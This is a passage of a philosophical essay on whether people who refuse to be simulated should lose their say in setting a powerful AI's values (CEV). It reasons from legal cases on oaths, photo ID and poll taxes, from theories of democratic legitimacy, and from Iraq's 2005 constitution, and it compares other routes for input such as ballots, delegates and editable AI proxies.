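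Less than four months after that judgment, the same court rejected a complaint from Martin McGuinness. He belonged to Sinn Féin, an Irish republican party whose MPs will neither swear nor affirm allegiance to the British monarch. Mid-Ulster had elected him in 1997, after he told voters that he would not take the oath. The Speaker then barred members who refused to swear or affirm from using the House's offices, research services and other facilities. In *McGuinness v. the United Kingdom* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights called the oath a reasonable condition of office in a country with a monarch, and said that he had "voluntarily renounced" his seat.

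That last remark can't explain why Buscarini won and McGuinness lost. If Buscarini had held out and lost his seat, San Marino could have said that he had renounced it too. The judges relied more on what each oath required. McGuinness did not have to profess a religion, and after swearing allegiance he could still have argued for a republic in the Commons. This reasoning is not entirely convincing, because he would still have had to declare loyalty to a queen whose authority he rejected. The judges added that he could put his constituents' views to ministers outside the chamber. They accepted that states may attach conditions to voting and standing for election if these serve a legitimate aim, are proportionate to it, and leave the "very essence" of the right intact.

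Neither oath stopped anyone from voting. Mid-Ulster's electors knew about the oath and could have chosen a candidate willing to take it. Someone who refuses a condition on taking part is in a worse position than those electors because she loses her own say.

### Photographs and a second journey

A 2005 Indiana law requires people who vote in person to show photo identification. Someone with a religious objection to photographs may cast a provisional ballot, but officials count it only if she goes to the county court clerk's office within ten days and signs a sworn statement about her objection. Szulewski points out that she has to do this after every election, and that Amish voters might have to travel there by horse and buggy.

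The challengers lost six to three in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Crawford v. Marion County Election Board* (2008), but the majority split evenly over the reasons. Justice Stevens and two colleagues weighed the burden on particular groups of voters against Indiana's reasons for the law, and held that even a slight burden needs a justification. Indiana wanted to stop people from impersonating other voters, although the record contained no example of this happening there. Stevens still upheld the law, because the challengers wanted the Court to strike down all of it and had produced almost no evidence about religious objectors. He found it hard to see why Indiana made these objectors come back after each election when it already issued them driving licences without photographs.

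Justice Scalia and two others would have considered only the burden on voters in general. He described the special arrangements for objectors as "an indulgence" that Indiana could offer but was not required to.

Refusers would have little chance under Scalia's approach, because the average burden is small if most people don't mind being simulated. His approach is practical for elections, because officials need to know the rules beforehand and judges can't investigate every voter's circumstances. But builders who run their process once don't need a rule that courts can apply to thousands of elections. The approach would also have kept the Quakers out of Parliament, because most members found it easy to swear the oath.

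Pennsylvania's 2012 law was easier on people with religious objections to being photographed. They could get an identity card without a photograph after answering 18 questions about themselves and their faith, and then vote like everyone else. The state could therefore check their identity without requiring a second journey.

### A tax of $1.50

Virginia used to charge adults a tax of $1.50 a year, and let them vote in state elections only if they had paid it for the previous three years. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down this condition in *Harper v. Virginia Board of Elections* (1966). Justice Douglas, writing for the majority, reasoned that paying a tax has nothing to do with being qualified to vote, and that the small size of the tax made no difference.

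He contrasted the tax with literacy tests, which the Court had upheld because reading has "some relation" to using a ballot intelligently. That is a very low standard, and a condition can meet it and still be a bad reason to exclude someone from a decision. Registrars had used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, and Congress later banned them.

Justice Black dissented, arguing that Virginia could reasonably want the revenue and believe that people who paid would take more interest in the state's welfare. Builders might similarly argue that the 80 people who agreed to be simulated take more interest in the AI's goals. But willingness to meet a condition is a poor measure of interest when people have other reasons to refuse. A person who refuses because she fears that her copy will suffer may care more about the AI's goals than most participants do.

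Douglas's reasoning covered people who "fail to pay" as well as those who can't. A rich Virginian who neglected to pay kept his vote and didn't have to show that he objected to the tax on grounds of conscience. So if a condition doesn't help to collect people's choices, it doesn't matter why they refuse it.

### What to ask about a condition

Builders could draw four questions from these cases:

1. Do they need the condition in order to collect what people want?
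2. Does another route exist, or could they provide one at a reasonable cost?
3. How heavy is the burden on the people who object, as opposed to the average person?
4. Is the objection one of conscience?

A conscientious objection matters because extra effort can't overcome it. Officials can ask a lazy voter to try harder or lend a poor one the bus fare, but neither would have helped Archdale. A condition can also be too heavy a burden for someone who has no moral objection to it. For example, a photo ID requirement may be too heavy a burden for an elderly voter who can't get hold of her birth certificate.

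The burden also includes what people lose if they don't comply. Bennett (2014), in *Penal Disenfranchisement*, tentatively suggests that the main harm to prisoners who can't vote is the loss of equal status with other citizens, since one vote gives a prisoner very little control over the law. He also notes that prisoners as a group may lose more, because politicians who don't need their votes can ignore their interests. Both points apply to refusers, even when billions of people take part.

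Bennett also rejects the argument that criminals forfeit their vote by breaking a social contract. Nobody signed the contract, and even if someone had, breaking it would only permit the state to remove their vote, not give the state a reason to. He thinks disenfranchisement could be a fair punishment, but only for the most serious crimes. By that standard, it would be odd to impose it on people for declining a brain scan.

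### Five people who refuse

The reasons for refusing give different answers to the questions about burden, conscience and other routes.

| Reason for refusing | What it would cost to comply | Conscience? | What might remove the objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fear for the simulation | Risking serious harm to someone else, as they see it | Yes | Any route that does not run a detailed model of a mind |
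| Privacy | Exposing secrets, including some they have kept from themselves | Sometimes | Choosing what to disclose |
| Distrust of the builders | Giving a model of themselves to people who might misuse it | Usually not | An independent body to collect their views |
| Opposition to the project | Helping with something they think wrong | Yes | A way to register a "no" that nobody can present as support |
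| Indifference | A few minutes | No | There is no objection to remove |

The person who fears for the simulation has the best case. She resembles Pease, except that she worries about harming someone else. The contradiction in the San Marino case also applies to her, because the process ought to represent people's views about simulated minds, and the builders would be excluding people for acting on one of those views.

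Someone who values privacy is more like the voter who objects to photographs, and whether the condition disenfranchises them depends a lot on how much the builders want to know. Giving a model enough information to uncover Fred's real reason for wanting to kill Steve is a far heavier burden than being photographed. Providing Leike's page or two of life story is a light one by comparison. If people could also leave out whatever they liked, it would be hard to call the requirement disenfranchisement.

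Distrust is harder to assess, because the builders are judging a complaint about themselves. They could offer a safeguard against the specific fear, such as letting outsiders hold the data and delete it afterwards. A person who still refused without giving a further objection would have a weaker complaint, though her distrust of the builders might turn out to be justified.

The opponent of the project is in roughly McGuinness's position. The Strasbourg judges thought a republican could take the oath and then argue against the monarchy, and the builders could likewise tell an opponent to let his simulation argue against the AI. However, an oath does little for a monarchy, whereas the project depends on simulations. McGuinness could also lobby ministers from outside, and take his seat later if he changed his mind.

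An indifferent person could have complied easily and had no reason not to. If the builders need simulations, they can fairly leave her out after a clear warning. If they don't need them, leaving her out is unfair, as it was to deny the vote to a Virginian who forgot to pay the poll tax.

### Is being simulated more like filling in a ballot?

Builders have a strong reply to this. Parliament could drop the oath because swearing it was separate from voting. Members swore once and then voted for years, and those who affirmed instead voted in the same way. In CEV, the simulation of a person is itself her input, so someone who refuses it has no separate vote to cast. On this view, she is refusing to fill in a ballot and can't complain that it wasn't counted.

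The reply does show that simulation is unlike the poll tax, because a builder who only collected opinions would not be collecting volitions. Fred, for example, wants the diamond but would mistakenly write in to ask for the empty box.

But the builders chose the design, and a designer can make almost any condition the input. Suppose Virginia had replaced its ballot papers with a glass jar for each candidate. Citizens vote by dropping $1.50 into a jar, and officials count the money. The payment is now the vote itself, but the system still excludes people who can't afford it, needlessly, because Virginia could have used paper. So builders who point out that the simulation is the input must also show that they couldn't obtain a similar input in a less objectionable way.

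That would be difficult if the AI needed a detailed model of every mind. But if crude guesses can get part of the answer right, as Yudkowsky suspected, the AI could make a rough estimate from what a refuser chose to write down, such as what she values and whose judgement she trusts. The estimate would be vaguer than one for a participant, but it would be the same kind of input. The ballot reply is even weaker against Leike's scheme, because people can deliberate without a model to imitate them.

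A ballot also takes much less from the voter than a detailed simulation does. She decides what to put on it, can check it before it goes into the box, and reveals nothing else about herself. A detailed simulation is more like a polling station where officials read each voter's diaries and work out how she would have voted. It also raises the concern that the simulation itself might suffer, which a ballot paper does not.

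The reply does succeed against a refuser who won't state her wishes or let anyone estimate them by any method, because she has refused every possible input. It's harder to decide what to do about someone who will state her wishes but forbids the AI to work out what she would want on reflection. The builders could count her opinions as they stand, but her say would then differ from everyone else's. It might be worse, because the AI would give her the empty box she asked for. For some people it would be better, and they might refuse for that reason alone.

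### Refusing in order to bargain

If refusing brings an advantage, people with no objection to simulation may start to refuse. A group could, for instance, refuse to take part unless the builders promise that the AI will favour its region.

Holding out gives people leverage only when the builders need them to take part. If all 100 people had to agree, any one of them could demand concessions. If the rule required 85 to take part, a group of 16 could do the same. But the builders can give refusers a vote without giving them a veto, by offering them another way to vote before a deadline and going ahead once it has passed. Twenty people who threaten to refuse would then have about as much power as twenty who threaten to vote against the proposal, which is common in parliaments.

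A refusal can be sincere even if it has a political motive. San Marino accused Buscarini of bringing his case for political ends, but the European Court of Human Rights dismissed the objection because all he had done was announce that he would take his case there. The Speaker worried that Sinn Féin MPs would enjoy the benefits of the House without the responsibilities. Parliament has since found a compromise that doesn't require anyone to judge their motives. The Hansard Society reports that they can claim expenses for offices and staff, but get no salary and cannot sit or vote until they take the oath or affirm.

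Builders could test whether refusers are sincere. Under *Section 3505.19* of the Ohio Revised Code, a voter without photo identification may sign a declaration that she has "a sincere religious objection" to photographs, and lying on it is a felony. The penalty probably deters casual abuse. But someone who refuses for privacy doesn't want to explain her deepest beliefs. Nugent (2021), an Irish campaigner, notes in *European court case on religious oaths* that the European Court of Human Rights has ruled against making people reveal their beliefs to avoid a religious oath. A test that accepted only religious objections would also exclude atheists such as Charles Bradlaugh.

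Removing the advantage would be simpler. The builders could give both routes the same weight but make the alternative take slightly more effort, perhaps an hour of writing instead of ticking a box. Most people with no real objection would then tick the box, and nobody would have to question those who chose to write. The extra effort must stay small, unlike Indiana's courthouse visits, which went well beyond what the state needed.

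None of this would deter Fred, who hates Steve. If he suspects that a wiser version of himself would disown the hatred, he does better to refuse the simulation and write in to ask the AI to hurt Steve. The builders could prevent this by disregarding hostile wishes about other people in both simulations and written submissions, much as Cederborg's rule would. They would still have to deal with milder cases, such as a man who would rather not find out whether his cherished political opinion survives better information. The 80 participants, who have let the AI correct their opinions, could fairly object if his counted in full without correction. But if the builders give less weight to all written submissions, they also penalise the woman who fears for her copy, who might have welcomed the correction if the AI could have made it without creating a copy.

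## Can a decision that binds everyone be legitimate without the refusers' input?

Suppose the builders give written submissions full weight, and some of the 20 refusers still send nothing. The AI's goals will bind them anyway. A new government likewise rules people who didn't vote, and few people deny its right to do so. Philosophers call that right *legitimacy*, the moral standing of a decision or an authority to bind people. Whether the AI's goals could be legitimate depends on who ought to have a say in them, and on whether those people have to use it.

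### Everyone affected and everyone who must obey

In Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock* (2021), a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere. Some countries get milder weather and others get worse storms. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, ask who else should have had a say. Under the *all-affected principle*, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say, which here means everybody on Earth. Under the *all-subjected principle*, only those who must obey the decision should have a say. A farmer abroad who loses her crops to a storm would have none, because the decision doesn't require her to do anything.

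The political scientist Robert Dahl thought the all-affected principle was very likely the best general rule anyone would find, but he worried about its implications. A friend in Latin America had suggested, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections. The philosopher Robert Goodin accepted such implications in 2007. He noticed that the principle is circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters choose, which depends on who the voters are. He avoided this problem by giving a vote to everyone whom any possible decision might affect. Fung and Gray report that he would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that could possibly affect them. This is hard to reconcile with a world of separate countries, but it suits a worldwide AI very well, since the AI's goals could affect anyone.

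Arash Abizadeh, a political theorist at McGill University, argues in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008) that a state owes a justification to everyone it coerces, because coercion subjects one person to another's will. He counts as coercion both threats of punishment and acts that directly remove a person's options, as when a border guard physically holds someone back. He concludes that states must justify their border controls to foreigners as well as citizens, in institutions where both can take part. The Swedish political theorist Ludvig Beckman ties the principle to legal duties instead of coercion.

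The difference matters for an AI that gives few orders. If it quietly makes certain things impossible, it imposes no legal duties, so on Beckman's version nobody may count as subject to it. On Abizadeh's version, everyone whose options it removes is subject to it. The all-affected principle covers these people either way. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, suggest treating the all-subjected principle as one part of the all-affected principle, partly because even the best account of being subject to a law has serious difficulties.

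### Is a fair opportunity enough?

Neither principle requires everyone to contribute. Dahl wrote of a right to participate, and Abizadeh says that people subject to power must have the opportunity "actually to participate" on terms consistent with their freedom and equality. Someone who ignores a fair opportunity to participate has still had one. In a chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (Fung and Gray, 2024), Goodin describes both principles as rules about who should have a vote, and neither requires anyone to cast it. So the AI's goals could be legitimate even if some refusers contributed nothing.

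The word "actually" still rules out justification that is only hypothetical. Abizadeh contrasts democratic theory with a form of liberalism that accepts a law if someone *could* justify it to each person as a free and equal individual, even if nobody consults them. An enlightened autocrat could pass that liberal test by issuing good laws. Builders who leave the refusers out and tell the AI to treat them kindly might pass it too, but they would fail the democratic test.

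CEV is a borderline case because it acts on what people would want rather than what they say. Abizadeh leaves open whether people may take part through representatives, so someone who agrees to be simulated could perhaps count the simulation as her representative. Someone who refuses to be simulated and has no other way to participate has neither taken part nor had the opportunity to.

Lotteries help to show what is wrong with leaving her out. Suppose the builders had money for only 80 simulations and chose 80 of the 100 people at random. The 20 who lost the draw would contribute nothing, but they would have had the same chance as everyone else. Umbers (2017), in *The Institutions of Democracy*, notes that drawing lots doesn't obviously insult anybody's equal standing, although most people would still rank it below a vote. A rule that drops people for refusing simulation also produces 80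 inputs, but it selects people by their beliefs about simulation. It can remove a point of view altogether, which a fair draw would do only by bad luck.

### The case for going ahead without them

The builders might argue as follows:

1. Everyone had a fair chance to take part.
2. Leaving the refusers out respects their choice.
3. Nobody may block a decision that has to be made.
4. So the builders may go ahead on the participants' input alone.

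A chance to take part can be voluntary and still be unfair, depending on its terms. Lever and Volacu (2018), in *Should Voting Be Compulsory?*, imagine a country where voting is optional but citizens have to organise the elections and keep them honest without help from the state. Nobody there is forced to vote or forbidden to, yet the system doesn't treat people as equals. An invitation that a conscientious objector can't accept has a similar defect. The claim that refusers had a fair chance is true of the indifferent, and of anyone who turned down both a simulation and a written alternative.

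The claim about respect repeats Conant's mistake about women's votes, because a refuser who said no to a model of her mind didn't ask to lose her say. Losing it may harm her even if, as the builders may reply, the participants wish her well and the AI will look after her. Emma Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich give an example in a chapter that Fung and Gray summarise. The Gates Foundation spent about $100 million on AIDS treatment and care in Botswana, and deaths from AIDS fell sharply. Over the same period infant mortality rose and maternal mortality spiked, and some observers blame the foundation's higher pay for drawing doctors and nurses away from primary care. The people who suffered had few ways to tell the foundation what was happening. Saunders-Hastings and Reich add that deciding what is good for people without consulting them is disrespectful even when it does no harm.

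The builders are right that one person shouldn't be able to stop a decision everybody needs. It is much less clear that permanently fixing an AI's values is such a decision. If a rival group were about to release a dangerous AI, someone would have to act quickly, but the action could be narrow. Arbital recommends against using CEV for the first very powerful AI, which should instead carry out a limited task that removes the immediate danger. People could turn to CEV afterwards. On that plan, the value-setting process comes after the emergency, when the builders have time to wait for written answers.

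The conclusion also goes further than the third premise supports. Having a vote doesn't give someone a veto, so the builders can count the refusers' votes and still overrule them, as a parliamentary majority regularly overrules the opposition.

### When the people who stay away care most

Saunders, who defends a right not to vote, also argues in *Increasing turnout* (2010) that low turnout can be good for democracy because it may leave more of the decision to the people it affects most. In a town of 100 adults voting on whether to close the swimming pool, 30 might swim every week, while the other 70 never swim and would slightly prefer a lower tax bill. If everyone votes, the pool closes by 70 to 30. If all the swimmers vote but only 20 of the non-swimmers do, it stays open by 30 to 20. That is arguably the better result, since making all 70 vote would let their slight preference override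 the swimmers' much stronger one.

This works because the people who stay away have less at stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey state the underlying principle that power over a decision should be proportional to each person's stake in it. They think equal votes suit ordinary elections because citizens' stakes are roughly equal, and they would give some power to everyone with a positive stake. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* treats proportional power as a problem for the all-affected principle, because rights based on people's interests need not be equal. Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* (2020) also discusses weighting votes by how much a decision affects each person, but criticises Brighouse and Fleurbaey's version.

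The disagreement hardly matters for refusers, because an AI that shapes everyone's whole life gives everyone an enormous stake, and every version of proportional power gives some say to a person with that much at stake. At most, the principle might justify giving refusers a smaller say on particular matters. For example, if the builders ask what should happen to the stored simulations, the participants have more at stake because the simulations are of them, and a refuser could hardly object to their having more influence.

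Refusing to be simulated also doesn't show that someone has little at stake, whereas staying at home in the town was a rough sign of indifference about the pool. Dropping refusers could therefore let mild preferences defeat strong ones, which is the opposite of the effect Saunders likes.

In an address published in 1997, the political scientist Arend Lijphart argued that low turnout is also unequal turnout, because poorer and less educated people are the first to stop voting. Lever (2008) reports in *Compulsory Voting* that the difference in British turnout between the top and bottom quarters of earners rose from 7 percentage points in the 1960s to about 13 in 2005, though she adds that age and education are better predictors of voting than income. When fewer poor people vote, politicians have less reason to court the poor, who then have less reason to vote. Lijphart thought of "one person,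 one vote" as a limit on each person's influence, and he wanted compulsory attendance at the polls to set a minimum as well.

His critics deny that unequal turnout makes a government illegitimate. Saunders (2011), in *The democratic turnout 'problem'*, says that when unequal turnout deepens a group's disadvantage, we should object to the disadvantage. Lever and Volacu base legitimacy on the fairness of the contest, which gives losers a reason to accept the outcome however many people took part. Both replies are persuasive for elections and support the builders up to a point, since 20 missing inputs don't by themselves make the result illegitimate. But refusers who had no acceptable way to take part were never in the contest. And if their absence leaves them badly off, the remedy Saunders prefers would have to come from an AI whose goals other people supplied.

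Lijphart's floor is no better for refusers if it means simulating everyone. Richard (2021), in *Compulsory Voting and Symbolic Representation*, draws on the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's point that a representative can serve people's interests even if they don't believe in her as their representative. Richard argues that many abstainers stay away because they believe in none of the candidates, and that forcing them to vote doesn't change this. Similarly, even if an involuntary simulation got a refuser's interests right, she would still deny that it represented her.

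Without any input from her, though, the AI may get her interests wrong. The political theorist Kevin Elliott argues that politicians may neglect or misunderstand groups that don't vote, and concludes that people have a duty to vote. Saunders (2025) disputes this duty in *Voting, Representation, and Institutions*. Even if there is no such duty, misunderstanding is a larger danger here than in an election. Politicians meet non-voters on the doorstep and read about them in surveys, whereas the AI would know 80 people in great detail and might have no such information about the other 20.

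### Domination by those who took part

Heather Lardy's objection to abstention rests on a view of freedom that goes back to the Roman republic. On this view, a slave with a kindly master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because he could do so whenever he liked. People are free when nobody has arbitrary power over them. Lardy thinks non-voters risk subjecting themselves to such power, because the voting majority can ignore them or override their interests.

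Saunders replied with a comparison from Philip Pettit, the best-known modern defender of this idea of freedom. Citizens are like editors of their laws, who needn't change a text they are happy with. A citizen who doesn't vote is protected because she can still intervene by voting next time, marching or breaking the law in protest.

A refuser loses that protection once the AI's goals are final, because no one can correct them afterwards, and protesting is useless if the AI has no reason to respond.

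Lardy's argument doesn't fully apply here either. Her voters dominate because they keep their power from one election to the next, but the 80 participants can't change the AI's goals later any more than the refusers can. They hold arbitrary power over the refusers only while the process is running. After that, everyone lives under the same AI, and if it dominates the refusers, it dominates the participants too. The refusers' complaint is that only the participants helped to choose the AI's character.

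### Iraq in 2005

In January 2005 Iraqis elected a 275-seat assembly to write a permanent constitution. Sunni Arabs, about a fifth of the population, had dominated the state under Saddam Hussein and expected the Shia majority to win. American troops had stormed the mainly Sunni city of Falluja two months earlier, and an association of Sunni clerics called for a boycott. The Iraqi Islamic Party, the main Sunni party, withdrew in December. Insurgents also threatened to kill people who voted, so nobody could tell how many people stayed home in protest and how many out of fear.

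National turnout was about 58%, but in Anbar, the province that contains Falluja, it was about 2%. The whole country formed a single constituency, and parties won seats in proportion to the votes cast, so a province with very low turnout had almost no effect on who was elected. Sunni Arabs won about 17 seats. With a fixed number of seats per province, Anbar would have kept its share regardless of turnout. Iraq moved to provincial seats for its next election, in December.

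At first the winners more or less took the view that the boycotters had had their chance. The committee that would draft the constitution had 55 members, two of them Sunni Arabs. But a constitution that the Sunnis rejected might feed the insurgency, so American officials pressed for a broader committee. In the summer it added 15 more Sunni Arabs as members and others as advisers, none of them elected. In July gunmen killed one of the new members and an adviser, and the remaining Sunnis suspended their work for several days. Shia and Kurdish leaders settled much of the final text among themselves, and in August most of the Sunni negotiators rejected it, mainly because they feared that its federal system would break up the country and leave them with little of the oil.

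The draft then went to a referendum, where it would pass with a majority of the national vote unless two-thirds of the voters in at least three provinces rejected it. The Kurds had wanted this safeguard, but it now gave the Sunnis a real chance of defeating the draft. Early in October the assembly reinterpreted the rule so that approval required a majority of the ballots cast, but rejection in a province required two-thirds of all registered voters. A Sunni who stayed at home would then have helped the constitution to pass. The United Nations objected, and the assembly reversed itself within days.

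Shortly before the vote, party leaders agreed that the next parliament would set up a committee to propose amendments, and the Iraqi Islamic Party backed the constitution. On 15 October about 63% of registered voters took part, including many Sunnis who had stayed away in January, and 78.6% of those voting approved it.

| Province | Share voting no | Enough to count as a rejection? |
| --- | --- | --- |
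| Anbar | 97% | Yes |
| Salahuddin | 82% | Yes |
| Nineveh | 55% | No |

A third rejection would have sunk the constitution, so Nineveh's voters saved it.

The Sunnis lost seats in one assembly because of the boycott, but they kept their say, since they could vote in October and again in December. The majority also decided that it needed their input and found another way to get it after they had declined to give it in the normal way. It is harder to judge how much good this did. The 15 members joined late and could be outvoted or bypassed, and Iraq still slid into sectarian civil war in 2006. People who accept a bad settlement because they can revise it later also rely on somebody to keep that promise. The amendment committee produced recommendations in 2007, but no amendments followed.

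### Authority without consent

The October vote bound the Iraqis who had voted no. If a decision's authority over such people doesn't come from their consent, it must come from something else, and several of the possible sources could also apply to refusers.

In 1955 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart suggested a principle of fair play, under which people who benefit when others limit their freedom by following shared rules owe those others the same restraint. Lijphart calls non-voters free-riders on these grounds, and Umbers uses a similar argument to defend compulsory voting. In the builders' version, the participants accepted the burden of being modelled and the refusers will enjoy the benefits, so the refusers should at least go along with the result.

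Robert Nozick objected to Hart with a story about neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day. Someone who has enjoyed listening from his window doesn't owe them a day of his own, because he never asked for the broadcasts and couldn't avoid them. Refusers couldn't avoid the AI either. Lever and Volacu add that a free-rider, like a queue-jumper, tries to take advantage of others, which isn't true of a person who stays away for reasons of conscience. And if refusers do owe a fair share of the work, the natural response is to ask for it in a form they can give, whereas builders who exclude them prevent them from contributing.

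John Rawls proposed a natural duty to support and comply with just institutions that apply to us, even if we never agreed to them or gained from them. This duty could bind a refuser to the AI's goals if the process that set them was just, even if the process had some flaws, since no real procedure is perfect. But Rawls limited the injustice that people have to put up with. Over time, its burden should fall more or less evenly across the groups in a society. If leaving out the refusers is an injustice, one group bears all of it permanently.

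Basing legitimacy on democratic equality does more for people who are left out. The philosopher Thomas Christiano notes that people disagree about justice and tend to favour their own side without noticing. He argues that giving each person an equal vote publicly treats them as equals, and that anyone who defies the result puts their own judgment above everyone else's. On this view, the result also binds abstainers, because they had the same power as others and chose not to use it. *Authority, Equality and Democracy* also argues that a political authority's legitimacy depends partly on fairness, and that political power must therefore be distributed equally.

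On this account, the AI's goals would have authority over an indifferent person who ignored a fair invitation, but not over a refuser who had no acceptable way to respond. The builders put the participants' judgment above the refuser's, so she insults nobody by rejecting what the participants decided.

The builders could best defend their process with a theory in which only results matter. According to Umbers, instrumentalists hold that democracy is justified because, over the long run, it produces morally better outcomes than any feasible alternative. If a value-setting process without the refusers gave excellent results, an instrumentalist could accept it. But the theory doesn't protect the participants either. If the builders found that 30 simulations produced the same goals as 80, they could drop the other 50 people too, and under the theory those 50 would have no grounds for complaint.

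### Infants, animals and the dead

Arbital gives several reasons why CEV should cover small children, uncontacted tribes and people whose frozen brains doctors might one day revive, although none of them can vote. Ignoring the wishes of powerless living people seems nastier than ignoring those of the dead. The powerless will be present in the future that the AI shapes, and their relatives might take offence at their exclusion. "Everyone alive" is also a *Schelling point*, a simple line that people can agree on without haggling.

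The page excludes animals and the dead. It argues that building animals' wishes into the starting point could make a mistake permanent, and that if including them is right, the extrapolated humans will see this and do it themselves. Builders might say the same about refusers. They could start with the 80 and trust them to bring in the 20, if that were right, once they knew more and had thought longer.

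Arbital acknowledges that this reasoning would equally allow the project's contributors to extrapolate only themselves and trust their wiser selves to include the rest of humanity. To avoid that conclusion, the page appeals to who is around to object. Animals aren't sponsoring the project or allowing it to proceed, and they won't be angry at being left out. The page says the dead physicist Leo Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us". Refusers, however, are alive and may already be objecting publicly.

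| Consideration | Small children | The dead | Refusers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will they live in the AI's future? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can they object to being left out? | Not themselves, but relatives can | No | Yes |
| Are they inside the line "everyone alive"? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have they said no to being modelled? | No | No | Yes |

Refusers meet every condition that small children meet, and they can object more effectively. Only the difference in the last row could count against them. Extrapolating a baby's wishes doesn't override a decision, because the baby hasn't made one, but modelling an adult who has said no might itself be nasty to her. That is a reason to find out what she wants by some other means, but her wishes still matter no less than a baby's.

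These reasons depend partly on keeping the peace, so they are weaker than they look. A commenter on the Arbital page argues that counting "everyone alive, equally" isn't the obvious choice. A rich person might propose weighting people by their present influence, and someone with many children might want to count future generations. If the purpose is to avoid conflict, the commenter suggests, each person should get enough influence to have no reason to defect. Twenty refusers with no money and no allies might get very little under that rule. The principle that it is wrong to ignore powerless people protects them better, because it applies most strongly when they can't cause trouble.

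### A decision that nobody can revise

Someone who votes for 60 years in a country with elections every four years has about 15 chances to choose its government. If officials wrongly strike her off the register for one election, she loses a fifteenth of her say, and she can campaign to get back on. A refuser who is left out of a value-setting process that runs only once loses her entire say. Exclusion is therefore a much more serious wrong when the decision is final. Builders might get away with a careless register in an ordinary election, but they would need a far better reason to exclude someone from a process that won't be repeated.

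A final decision also makes its mistakes permanent. Arbital's example is the ancient Greeks inventing superintelligence and programming in their own values, so that the future consists of glorious deaths in battle. CEV is supposed to prevent this, and its defenders might think it makes the refusers' input unnecessary. Suppose the 20 believe that detailed simulations can suffer. If that is a matter of fact, better-informed versions of the 80 should discover it too, and leaving out the 20 would not change the outcome.

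The outcome is less clear when the disagreement is about values. People could know everything about simulated minds and still disagree about how much suffering is acceptable for the sake of a better future, or whether anyone should hold that much power over others. The extrapolated 80 might never come to share the refusers' view on such a question. Leaving the refusers out would then permanently change the AI's goals, and no later discovery would reveal a mistake, because everyone whose wishes the AI consults would be content.

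Including people can also be a permanent mistake, as Arbital says about animals, but wrongly excluding the 20 is the larger error. If the builders wrongly include them, each participant's share of an equal vote falls from 1.25% to 1%, whereas wrongly excluding them cuts each refuser's share from 1% to nothing.

While the builders wait, people will die of diseases that the AI could have cured, and a less scrupulous group may finish first. Waiting a few more months to avoid a permanent error is still worthwhile if the builders can obtain a person's wishes in a form she accepts. They have no such reason to wait for someone who has refused every way they can devise to learn her wishes.

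## In what other ways could a refuser have a say?

Parliament let Quakers affirm instead of swearing an oath, and still got the promise it wanted. Similarly, builders who want to know what refusers think the AI should do have at least five ways to find out that don't require a simulation, and a refuser could use more than one.

| Route | What it carries | What it loses beside a full simulation | Reasons for refusing that it respects |
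| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ballot or written statement | Her own answers to the questions on the form | Answers to later questions, and what she would think if she knew more | Fear for the simulation, privacy, and opposition if the form allows a "no" |
| Human delegate she chooses | The judgement of someone she trusts, even on new questions | Anything the delegate doesn't know or doesn't agree with | Fear, privacy, and some of the distrust |
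| AI proxy she writes and corrects | What she tells it, applied to many questions | Whatever she leaves out, which the model fills with common opinions | Privacy, some distrust, and fear if she thinks the proxy too simple to suffer |
| Right to object to the result | Her verdict on the finished goals | Any part in shaping them | All of them |
| Later chance to join | Any of the above, once she has seen what the AI does | Influence over everything that happens before she joins | Distrust, and fears that later research might settle |

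### Answering for herself

A ballot or a letter suits more refusers than any other way of contributing in advance. Someone who worries about what would happen to a copy of her doesn't have to be copied, someone who values her privacy reveals only her answers, and an opponent can write "no". Someone who distrusts the builders still needs an honest count, but election officials have long experience of using observers and recounts to provide one.

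A direct answer also provides information that a language model has trouble predicting from a person's other answers. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) tested language models that imitate particular people. They measured the gap between each person's answer to a question and the average answer. If average support for a policy is 60 out of 100 and Ana's is 85, her gap is 25 points. In one of their datasets, about 2,000 Americans had answered the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart, and well over half of the variation in these gaps was stable. Most of the stable part was specific to the question, as when someone is unusually keen on one policy and unusually cool about another. People's earlier answers to the same question recovered 58% of that part, while a language model that had their answers to many other questions, but not to that one, recovered about 10%.

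So builders with a particular question would do better to ask the refuser than to build that kind of model of her. The much more detailed simulation that Yudkowsky described might do better than a language model. A letter also can't cover questions that nobody thought to put on the form, and an AI that shapes the distant future will face many of them.

### Sending somebody she trusts

A refuser could have a say through *proxy voting*, which *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) describes as handing one's voting right to a representative. She could appoint her sister, her church or a campaign group, just as shareholders who can't attend a company meeting often appoint someone to vote for them.

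A delegate, such as the refuser's sister, can argue, bargain and deal with questions that come up after the forms have gone in. The refuser need confide only in the delegate, who may know her well enough to guess what she would say. But the delegate may guess wrong, or follow her own opinions when the two of them disagree.

Delegation would not help some refusers if builders accepted only simulated delegates. Someone who refuses because she thinks simulations can suffer would then have to ask her sister to be simulated instead, which she would find no better. Delegates would therefore need to be able to take part in person, but a person would not have time to answer the millions of small questions that Leike wanted simulated assemblies to answer.

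### A proxy that she writes and can correct

Software can answer that many questions. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes. When it joins a deliberation, it writes a short opinion from those notes, ranks the statements that other agents have proposed as a shared position, and may propose one of its own. A voting rule then picks the winning statement based on all the rankings. The user can edit the notes and the ranking, and can rewrite or withdraw the opinion. The site recalculates the result after each change.

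A refuser with privacy concerns might accept something close to this, since she decides what goes into the notes. Users can also connect an agent they run themselves on a model of their choice, which would help someone who distrusts the builders. Someone who fears for her copy might be reassured that a language model with a page of notes is nothing like a readout of her brain, but she may worry about language models too. An opponent of the project would probably rather send a ballot.

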